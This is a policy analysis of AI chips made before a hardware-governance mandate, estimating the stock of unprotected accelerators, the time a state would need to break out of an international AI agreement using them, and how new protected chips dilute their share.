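# AI chips made before a governance mandate: how much breakout capacity they provide and how it shrinks

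## What legacy accelerators are and why they offer a way out of an agreement

An accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Researchers have proposed several international agreements under which states would limit the most advanced AI development, largely by controlling accelerators. Many of these proposals would also require new chips to have built-in features that let outsiders verify or limit how their owners use them. Chips already sold lack those features, at least in a form that a treaty between rivals could rely on. A state with enough of these older chips, here called legacy accelerators, could break such an agreement without defeating any secure hardware.

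### Why agreements on AI would work through chips

Developers produce a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current capability, in a training run, a computation that occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. The run also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those and send them abroad, whereas only one party can hold a chip at a time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason to govern hardware, together with the small number of firms that can make it. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, according to *How to Catch a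 GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). With so few firms involved, inspectors could follow every new accelerator from a handful of factories.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, shows what such an agreement might contain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises it as a deal in which Washington and Beijing would agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. Frontier development would pause in 2035, once AI systems match the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would disclose its compute (computing capacity) and let inspectors count its chips and check its data centres. Developers could train models only in clusters that had passed an audit.

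Counting chips does not show what they are computing. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), an inspector in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a forbidden one. This is why there is interest in having the chips themselves produce evidence of what they compute.

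### What governance features do

Governance features, also called hardware-enabled mechanisms, are functions built into a chip or its enclosure that let others verify or limit how its owner uses it. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a verification mechanism and an enforcement mechanism would work.

If a rule requires developers to report the size of their training runs, their chips can help verify the reports. Each chip contains a meter that counts, for example, clock cycles, and a security module that generates a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key goes to the verifier in advance, while the private key stays on the chip. When the run ends, the chip signs the meter readings with its private key. The verifier uses the public key to check that the readings came from that chip and that nobody has altered them, without seeing the model or the data. A developer could still report from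 only some of its chips, so the verifier also needs to know which chips belonged to the cluster.

A regulator can enforce an agreement through offline licensing, in which each digital licence allows a chip to do a fixed amount of computation. The chip holds the regulator's public key in memory that the owner cannot change, so it rejects forged licences. Each licence names one chip, so the owner cannot use it on others, and carries a number that rises with every issue, so the owner cannot use it twice. Once the chip has done the licensed work, it shuts down or slows until a new licence arrives. The regulator can therefore stop a chip by withholding its next licence, without sending it an order.

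Verification and licences differ in what happens when an owner stops cooperating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a design in which a separate "guarantee processor" oversees the AI chip, and points out that verification cannot physically prevent a violation. The owner can stop reporting, and enforcement then depends on sanctions or other pressure. A licence still restricts an unwilling owner for as long as the hardware resists tampering.

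### The mandate date and the chips that precede it

The mandate date is the day from which all new accelerators in scope must carry governance features. A legacy accelerator is one made before that date without those features. Despite the name, legacy accelerators can be new and fast. A chip made without the features a week before the mandate date is a legacy accelerator, even if it is the fastest on the market.

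The number of legacy accelerators will depend on how soon governance features are ready. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that leading firms could add adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a further four years for sufficiently widespread deployment, and rates the mechanisms a treaty would need most as the least mature of the 20 it surveyed. Chipmakers will keep selling chips in the meantime, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that each year of delay adds to the pool of chips without the features, which are harder to govern.

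Because accelerators differ greatly in speed, their capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than number of chips. One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which by the convention of the research group Epoch AI is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A chip's H100e value is its own peak rate divided by that number. The seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100e. These rates come from specification sheets, and Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy for performance in practice.

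### Breakout and its margin

Breakout, a term from nuclear arms control, means leaving or violating an agreement to build AI systems that it forbids. Breakout time is how long it takes to build the forbidden system, and detection time is how long it takes other parties to learn of the violation, both measured from the start of the violation. Subtracting detection time from breakout time gives the breakout margin, the time left for a response.

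Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁷ operations, the strict limit in two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A state already has 200,000 H100e of legacy accelerators running in a data centre. Assuming they sustain 40 per cent of their peak rate, they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second and reach the limit in 73 days. If the other parties need 30 days to detect the run, they have 43 days left to respond before it reaches the limit. A real project would take longer because it would also include experiments, failed runs and further training after the main run.

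The margin is so short largely because the chips are already in place. A violator who had to build a data centre first would lose months. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows twelve. If detection still took 30 days, four extra months would lengthen the margin in the example to more than five months.

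Governments need time to decide and act, so Gan subtracts an implementation delay from the margin and counts only the remainder as the window for response. The margin can also be negative, meaning the other parties discover the project after the forbidden system exists.

Which chips matter depends on whether the violator breaks the agreement openly or in secret. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a Plan A author, rates the open breakdown of a deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project. When a state breaks out openly, detection time is close to zero and the margin is the full breakout time, so the chips that matter are the ones everybody knew about. A covert violator can use only chips that no declaration or inspection has located, and only as many as it can keep hidden.

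### Why this route limits the agreement at first

A state that wanted to break out using protected chips would first have to defeat the protections, which would add to its breakout time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state that openly abandons its commitments and assigns thousands of experts to find flaws. If they find one in the chip's logic, they may be able to exploit it across the whole fleet. If the flaw is physical, they must modify chips one after another, at a pace that depends on their equipment and on how many chips survive the operation.

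None of it applies to a legacy accelerator. The owner loads the training software and starts.

A violator will either defeat the security features on new chips or use legacy accelerators, whichever is faster, so an agreement can count on only the shorter of the two breakout times. If defeating the features on a protected fleet and then training the model would take two years, but legacy accelerators could do the job in 73 days, the breakout time is 73 days. Making the new features twice as hard to defeat would not change that. Better security on new chips lengthens breakout time only when the old chips can no longer do the job more quickly. Aarne and Petrie therefore treat stockpiles of unprotected chips as a separate line of attack, and expect "large quantities of recent, AI-relevant" unprotected chips to exist even after a full mandate.

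Aarne and Petrie note that the old chips matter only if the agreement is meant to hold everyone to a norm. If the aim is narrower, such as letting one developer prove how it trained one model, unprotected chips elsewhere don't matter. But Aarne and Petrie add that most real policy goals require some assurance about what all relevant actors are doing.

States could still govern legacy accelerators. Proposed measures include registers of existing chips, on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and devices outside the chip that measure its power use and network traffic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty and approaches for locating chips already in circulation. These measures shorten detection time and work well against a state that wants to stay in the agreement, but much less well against one that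 has decided to leave. Once that state has sent the inspectors home and unplugged the cameras, its legacy accelerators would run as before, whereas protected chips under a licensing scheme would stop when their last licences ran out.

### "Unprotected" is a matter of degree

Legacy accelerators have some security features. CNAS found in January 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had much of the functionality needed for on-chip governance. Google uses such functions to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The H100 has counters that track its operations, memory accesses and power consumption. It also has dedicated circuits that encrypt traffic between the chip and the rest of its server. However, O'Gara and colleagues think the direct links between accelerators would need similar circuits before a whole cluster could run encrypted.

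Manufacturers, however, designed these functions to protect the owner from outsiders or the manufacturer from casual misuse, whereas a treaty has to guard against cheating by the owner. CNAS observed that commercial versions do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. Ansari makes the same point about the H100's counters, which exist for debugging and which anyone can reach through the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). Even a chip's identity can be doubtful, since basic serial numbers are not robust against an adversary, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

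Whether an existing chip counts as protected therefore depends on who owns it. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and in an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and do not care who notices. Today's security functions, perhaps with a firmware update, might be good enough for a cloud company with a reputation to lose. A state in an open breakout belongs in the third setting, and the same chip is close to unprotected against it.

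Which chips count as legacy depends on what the agreement requires. A mandate that required only signed usage reports might accept some chips already on sale, while one that required enclosures able to resist tampering by a government laboratory would make every accelerator sold so far a legacy accelerator. The stricter mandate is the relevant one for breakout. Retrofitting, which means adding features to chips already in use, could bring some of them into compliance.

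### Two measures of the old chips

The legacy share is the fraction of the world's computing capacity that old chips provide, and it falls whenever factories deliver new protected chips. Those deliveries do not change whether the old chips are enough to train a system of a given capability, or how fast they could do it.

The legacy share of the world's computing capacity can shrink while the legacy chips become able to do more. Suppose the legacy stock at the mandate date is 20 million H100e, roughly the cumulative world total that Epoch AI's records implied in April 2026, and that it makes up all the capacity there is. If protected chips then double the world total every year and no old chip fails, after three years the total is 160 million H100e and the legacy share is one eighth. Suppose also that better algorithms halve the computation that a given capability requires each year. After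 three years, the old chips can do what 160 million H100e could have done with the algorithms of the mandate date. Their effective compute, which is computing capacity multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date, has grown eightfold on unchanged hardware. Both rates are invented for the illustration, but it is widely accepted that better algorithms let the same chips do more. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) bases an argument about export controls on this effect, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty would have to keep lowering its compute limit for the same reason.

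Aarne and Petrie accept that algorithms improve but still think the share of compute is what matters, because the improvements also help the actors with the most compute, who stay ahead and can use their stronger systems to build defences. On this view, it is enough to govern the moving frontier, and a fixed limit on capability is not worth defending forever. The argument is plausible for dangers that a better-equipped defender can contain, such as cyberattacks, but much weaker for a system that nobody can control once it exists, because being ahead of its builder may not help.

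It also assumes that the frontier moves. Under a pause like the one in Plan A, the frontier stays still, so a violator only has to reach a fixed target. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind a paused leader needs 12 months to catch up when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months two years later. These numbers are illustrative and assume that the follower's compute keeps growing. A violator limited to a fixed stock of legacy accelerators would have no such growth and would depend on better algorithms alone.

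## How many unprotected chips would exist when a mandate begins

Under a strict mandate, the legacy stock is every accelerator in the world on the mandate date. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the stock grew between 2.5 and 3.3 times during 2026, as recent sales trends suggest, a mandate starting at the end of 2026 would leave 50 to 66 million H100e unprotected.

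### Counting chips from revenue

Chipmakers rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so researchers infer the numbers, mostly from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how they do this for Nvidia, the largest seller, which reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. The researchers subtract the few per cent that comes from software and cloud services, then split the rest among Nvidia's chip models using what its executives tell investors about the sales mix. Finally, they divide each model's revenue by an average price based on press reports and analysts' estimates.

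Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its Blackwell generation of chips in the quarter ending January 2025. Epoch AI puts the price of a Blackwell B200 at $33,000 to $42,000, so that revenue corresponds to between 260,000 and 330,000 chips. Each performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so together they equal roughly 660,000 to 840,000 H100e. This range reflects only uncertainty about the price, not uncertainty about how Nvidia's revenue divides between models.

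Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October. The revenue model's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If Huang is right and the average Blackwell is as fast as the researchers assume, the model understates the stock by about 0.9 million H100e, or 5 per cent. The gap may be smaller, because Nvidia may have sold more of the slower Blackwell models than the researchers assume.

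There is less evidence for other makers. Google's chips come through Broadcom, a chip designer, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides by a modelled cost per chip. For Amazon it relies mainly on one company disclosure and the size of Amazon's data centres, and for Huawei on outside analysts. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in Amazon's. Most of its 90 per cent intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

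An error of that size is tolerable when choosing a mandate date. A stock that grows by a factor of 2.5 each year takes a little over five months to grow by a factor of 1.5, so misestimating the stock by that much is equivalent to getting the mandate date wrong by about five months. Governments are unlikely to control the date that closely anyway.

### What the count leaves out

The estimate counts every chip sold since 2022 as still working. This overstates the stock, but only slightly for now, because most of the capacity is too new to have worn out. The estimate also understates the stock by leaving out smaller makers, gaming chips, some of Nvidia's weaker data-centre chips, and chips that AMD, Amazon and Huawei sold before 2024. But according to Epoch AI, those three and the other makers without earlier data accounted for less than a tenth of production at the start of 2024.

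Installation time makes a bigger difference. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running if a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to service, and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. An open violator would start with the chips already running and add the others as it installed them. A covert violator might prefer the uninstalled chips, since nobody has yet linked them to a particular building.

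If a mandate covers only chips made after a certain date, legacy accelerators would also include unsold ones made before it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* misses these too, because it excludes unsold inventory held by Nvidia and other vendors.

The H100e unit also hides some of the difference between old and new chips, because it compares peak arithmetic, while running a finished model depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for plain computing capacity. A violator that wanted to run many copies of a model as well as train one would therefore get more from the newest legacy chips than their H100e figure implies.

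### How fast the stock grows

The published totals rose from "more than 15 million" to about 20 million H100e within a few months of 2026, mostly because the data about 2025 became more complete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first figure, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January. A table that Epoch AI published later that month adds up to about 18 million, but it covers Nvidia and Google only until about the end of October 2025 and AMD until September. Two more months at October's pace would add roughly 2 million, which brings the total to the later estimate of 20 million.

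Estimates of the growth rate depend on the starting year. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year (90 per cent interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. That period includes 2023, when the launch of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s and Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin by July 2026.

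Google's chips fit the lower rate. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, 2.5 times the roughly 0.8 million that the January table lists for a year earlier. For a mandate one or two years away, growth of 2.5 times a year is probably the better guide, and 3.3 would apply if something like the 2023 rush happened again.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, projected that the stock would grow 2.25 times a year. The stock grew faster than that in 2025, when it tripled, though sales growth since 2024 is not far above the forecast rate. Unlike the January table, AI 2027 counts only chips above a performance threshold set just below Nvidia's A100 of 2020. This excludes Google's TPU v5e and the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules and sold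 in China. The January table includes about 3.9 million of these two chips, but they amount to only 0.7 million H100e, 4 per cent of its total.

Anyone drafting a mandate will face the same choice of threshold. Leaving out the weaker chips would give inspectors millions fewer devices to check and exempt only a small share of world capacity. The exempted share would be larger in China, because H20s make up about a fifth of the capacity that Chinese customers bought legally.

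### Which chips make up the stock

The January table breaks down by maker and generation as follows.

| Chips | Million H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 6.4 | 35% |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 4.6 | 26% |
| Google TPU, all generations | 3.1 | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.9 | 10% |
| AMD Instinct | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.7 | 4% |
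| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Total | 18 | 100% |

Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in late 2024, and within a year they made up more than a third of the world's capacity. By then the A100, Nvidia's best chip until late 2022, made up less than 2 per cent. If capacity triples in a year, two thirds of it is less than a year old, and if it grows 2.5 times, 60 per cent is. If growth continues at such rates until the mandate begins, most legacy capacity will be less than a year old.

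### Where the chips are

A state attempting a breakout would use the chips within its reach, so the world total overstates what any violator would have. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, from customs records and domestic production, that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Applying those shares to the world total of 20 million H100e in late 2025 gives about 14 million for the United States, 2 million for China and 3 to 4 million for everyone else. These figures are approximate because the shares also cover part of 2026.

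Separate evidence supports the Chinese figure. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Huawei's chips and the versions Nvidia made for China together come to about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at another 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), for a total of 1.4 to 2.7 million. In May 2025, Epoch AI put China's share at 15 per cent, but that figure covered only a sample of known AI clusters, which held a minority of the world's capacity.

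Location matters more than ownership in an open breakout, because a government can seize any data centre on its own soil. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, but they have built some of it abroad, where the host government could seize it. Chinese companies rent compute in other countries, and they would probably lose access to it as soon as China broke an agreement.

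China's whole stock of 2 million H100e is not much larger than the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. It is also less concentrated than the American stock. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. But China's stock is still ten times the 200,000 H100e in the earlier example, which could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in 73 days. A state with a tenth of the world's chips can therefore have plenty for a forbidden training run.

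China's legacy stock when a mandate begins will depend mostly on how many foreign chips reach the country, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. When Epoch AI published its ownership estimates in April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to export the H200 to China, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 on the H100e measure. The American stock grows with spending by a few large companies. If the world delays a mandate, most of the added legacy capacity will be American, and China would have to consider that before accepting an agreement that protects only new chips.

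### What a delay costs

If the mandate had begun at the end of 2025, the legacy stock would have been the 20 million H100e already sold. If every government delayed the mandate by one year and the stock kept growing 3.3 times a year, it would reach 20 × 3.3 = 66 million H100e. A second year of delay would raise it to 66 × 3.3, or about 218 million. The table shows the results for the other two growth rates.

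| Growth per year | End of 2025 | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times (AI 2027) | 20 million | 45 million | 101 million |
| 2.5 times (sales since 2024) | 20 million | 50 million | 125 million |
| 3.3 times (sales since 2022) | 20 million | 66 million | 218 million |

Even in the slowest growth case, delaying the mandate by two years multiplies the legacy stock by five. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, each month of delay adds about 8 per cent. Starting from 50 million H100e, that is about 4 million in the first month, twice China's total stock at the end of 2025.

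The length of the delay depends on the engineering. CNAS estimates that adding adequate security to chips will take 18 months to four years. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years for secure enclosures added around chips and two to five years for new chips with the features built in. Their figures include the time for protected hardware to saturate the stock. Ansari cites a further four years for wide deployment, a figure from Aarne and colleagues. Adding this to CNAS's engineering time gives five and a half to eight years.

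These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A mandate can begin once factories can fit the features to every new chip, so its start date depends on engineering time. Deployment time determines how long a large legacy stock remains after that date. It is hard to tell how much of Scher and Thiergart's range is engineering and how much is deployment, but its lower end implies that factories could be ready within a year or two.

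If work had started at the end of 2026 with 50 million H100e in the world, and growth held at 2.5 times a year, CNAS's fastest case of 18 months would put the legacy stock at about 200 million H100e. The slowest case of four years would put it at nearly 2 billion. That growth rate is plausible for a delay of a year or two, but growth would almost certainly slow over four years. Google's latest TPUs draw about 410 watts per H100e, so 2 billion H100e would need some 800 gigawatts for the chips alone, against the 10 gigawatts or so that Epoch AI calculated for the stock in January 2026. More efficient chips would lower the figure, but nowhere near enough. Money is also a limit, as Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026 and sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after that.

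Delaying a mandate can still be worthwhile if it allows for stronger features. A government could mandate simple protections within a year, or wait two years for features that withstand a state laboratory, but the legacy stock would then be 2.5 times as large. Acting early would give some protection to chips that would otherwise have none. However, a chip with weak protection is little better than a legacy accelerator against a state in open breakout, so the early mandate might only appear to have reduced the stock. One way around this is to start with enclosures, which Scher and Thiergart expect sooner than redesigned chips, and add features to the chips themselves later.

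Announcing the date well in advance could also bring purchases forward, because buyers who wanted unrestricted chips would have a strong reason to order before the deadline. H20 sales may be an example. They reached a high of 362,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025, just before the United States stopped exports in April, but they had been rising every quarter since the chip's launch.

### Would location verification count?

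Lawmakers can require simpler measures much sooner. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the US Congress in May 2025, aims to catch smuggling by requiring advanced AI chips to have location verification before export, starting 180 days after the bill becomes law. That is too little time to redesign a chip, so manufacturers would have to rely on security functions that chips already have, with new firmware or software. The bill would also order a study of further security mechanisms that exported chips might need.

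Location verification can work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the position.

An international agreement could have each chip regularly prove that it is still in its declared data centre, so that inspectors would notice sooner if an owner moved chips to a hidden one. These proofs would also help with the gap in signed usage reports, where the verifier needs to know which chips belonged to a cluster.

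But location verification does not show what a chip is computing or limit what it can compute. A developer could carry out a forbidden training run in the building it had declared. A state in open breakout would ignore the server's requests, and its chips would keep working unless they had been designed to stop without a valid reply, which would amount to a licence. A breakout estimate should therefore still count accelerators that have only location verification as legacy accelerators, although they would be easier to find.

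Another obstacle is that the bill covers only exports, so it would not apply to chips that American companies buy and install at home. US law also does not govern the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. At the end of 2025, these two groups of chips made up about nine tenths of the computing capacity in the United States and China.

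## How new protected chips shrink the old chips' share

When a strict mandate begins, existing chips make up all of the world's AI computing capacity. Each new protected chip then reduces their share. The share can fall quickly because sales have grown so fast that each year's chips provide more computing capacity than all earlier chips combined, but only if that growth continues and the mandate covers nearly every new chip.

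### The dilution formula

Suppose the world has L H100e on the mandate date and total capacity then grows by a factor g each year. After t years the total is L × gᵗ. If every new chip is protected and every old chip still works, L of that total is unprotected. The legacy share is therefore L / (L × gᵗ) = 1/gᵗ.

| Growth per year | Legacy share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
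| 3.3 times | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2.25 times | 44% | 20% | 9% |
| 1.3 times | 77% | 59% | 46% |

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that quarterly sales have grown 2.5x a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. AI 2027 forecasts growth of 2.25x a year, and 1.3x represents a severe slowdown. The old chips fall to a tenth of world capacity in just under two years at 3.3x, two and a half years at 2.5x, and almost nine years at 1.3x.

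Sales records show that world capacity tripled during 2025, so if a mandate had begun at the end of 2024, legacy accelerators would have made up about a third of the total a year later. Epoch AI uses the same arithmetic to explain why its sales data do not go back further than 2022. It notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out. In the formula, chips more than two years old make up 1/g² of the total, which is 9 per cent at the fastest growth rate in the table and 16 per cent at 2.5. If growth fell below about 1.4 times a year, these older chips would be more than half of the stock, and Epoch AI's claim would no longer hold.

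The size of the legacy stock, L, cancels out of the formula, so it doesn't affect how fast the legacy share falls. If the stock grows from 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 125 million a year later, a mandate starting on either date leaves a legacy share of 16 per cent after two years. A government that looked only at the share would miss the 75 million H100e that the year's delay added to the legacy stock.

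*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI wants inspectors to locate the old chips rather than wait for new ones to outnumber them, because the absolute number of old chips matters.

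The old chips' share also depends on what the chips are used for, because capacity to run AI agents has been growing faster than computing capacity. At the rates Li gives in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the old chips would have 38 per cent of the world's 8-bit operations a year after a mandate but only 22 per cent of its capacity to run agents. The difference comes mostly from one generation of Nvidia chips. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 to run agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. In a test with a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of its calculated speed, so its true advantage may be smaller.

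Epoch AI does not expect growth of 4.6 times to last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is slower growth than that of the whole stock. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, should bring a gain of about 2.2 times per chip over the GB300.

### Whether growth will continue

If growth changes from year to year, the product of the yearly rates replaces gᵗ. Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 show those rates falling.

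AI 2027 gets its 2.25 by multiplying two trends. Each year, chips become about 1.35 times as powerful for a given area of silicon, and factories produce about 1.65 times as much chip area. Growth in chip area depends on high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory. AI 2027 projects that manufacturers will double their capacity for both each year but lose part of the gain because each generation is harder to make.

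When AI 2027 was published in April 2025, the supply of silicon wafers was not limiting AI chip production. AI chips had used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so output could grow by taking over lines that made other chips. Once AI chips occupy a large part of those lines, growth has to wait for new factories. AI 2027 therefore forecasts that growth in chip area will slow to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. If chips kept improving at the old rate, output of computing power would grow about 1.7 times a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate, the old chips would make up about a fifth of capacity after three years, compared with 9 per cent if it grew 2.25 times a year.

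Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), a supplement to a scenario about Europe's position in AI, draws on the earlier forecast but expects a sharper slowdown. In its estimate, growth falls from 3.4 times a year historically to 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. World capacity would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031.

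Gigawatts understate growth in computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. In AI 2027, data-centre power per H100e falls by about a fifth a year between 2023 and 2027. At that pace, annual growth of 1.25 times in gigawatts would mean about 1.5 times in H100e, and the old chips would still make up around 30 per cent of the total after three years. The 1.3 in the table is therefore pessimistic even for 2031, unless efficiency gains slow down too or an agreement limits production.

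There are already signs of these limits. Memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. That shortfall would exceed the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the start of 2026. A power shortage would delay the installation of chips before it delayed their manufacture, so protected chips might sit in warehouses while the old ones kept running. The old chips' share of working capacity would then be higher than sales figures suggest.

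Demand does not appear to be limiting the production of new chips. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Google's chip orders were still accelerating in late 2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing capacity in the third quarter as in the second, though one quarter at one company is weak evidence of the trend.

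Delaying the mandate enlarges the stock of old chips, and if growth is slowing, it also makes their share of the world's capacity shrink more slowly. Annual growth factors of 2.2, 1.9, 1.65, 1.4 and 1.25 for 2026 to 2030 roughly reproduce the rise to 370 gigawatts. With these factors, a mandate at the start of 2027 would leave the old chips with 23 per cent of the world's capacity three years later. If the mandate began a year later, they would have 35 per cent three years after it began, and the stock would be 1.9 times as large. Under steady growth, their share would shrink equally fast in both cases.

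### What an agreement does to chip production

An agreement could slow the growth of chip production even if it had no provisions on it. Companies buy accelerators partly because they expect better models, and a ban on training those models might make investors more cautious. Demand for tokens suggests that chip sales would hold up at first, because customers would still want to run existing models.

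A direct limit on production would have a much larger effect. Dilution comes almost entirely from new chips, so if factories make few of them, the old chips keep most of their share. The table starts from a stock that has been growing 2.5-fold a year and assumes no chips wear out.

| Production after the mandate | Legacy share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year | 40% | 16% | 6% |
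| Output stays at the last year's level | 63% | 45% | 36% |
| Stock may grow 10% a year | 91% | 83% | 75% |
| Production stops | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, factories add as many chips each year as they made in the last year before the mandate. At the old growth rate, that is 60 per cent of the stock at the time of the mandate. The old chips still make up more than a third of world capacity after three years.

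MIRI's draft treaty would let chip production continue, with monitoring from the manufacture of memory and processors to installation in a declared data centre. But a council, initially the United States and China, could limit annual output to replacing ageing chips plus "modest expansion for approved applications". The draft gives no figure for modest expansion, and the 10 per cent in the table is only an example. Replacing old chips as they failed would reduce the legacy share further. Under a fallback described in MIRI's notes on the treaty, states would ban the production of new AI chips if monitoring it proved infeasible.

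The drafters want the power to cap output so that a state that withdrew from the treaty would have fewer chips. In the example with 10 per cent growth, a stock of 50 million H100e reaches 67 million after three years. With uncapped growth of 2.5 times a year, it reaches about 780 million. Under the cap, legacy chips make up a much larger share of the stock, but the total is less than a tenth as large.

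Plan A, by contrast, would keep producing chips, because it relies on running millions to billions of AI systems to solve technical and social problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and send all of them to audited data centres. In the scenario, the government pays every citizen a dividend pegged to compute. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If capacity rose in proportion, it would grow eightfold each year, and chips from before 2033 would make up less than 2 per cent of the total by 2035.

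Plan A also assumes that 1.5 per cent of existing chips would stay hidden from inspectors. If world capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the hidden chips' share of it would fall to about 0.1 per cent in three years, although their number would stay the same.

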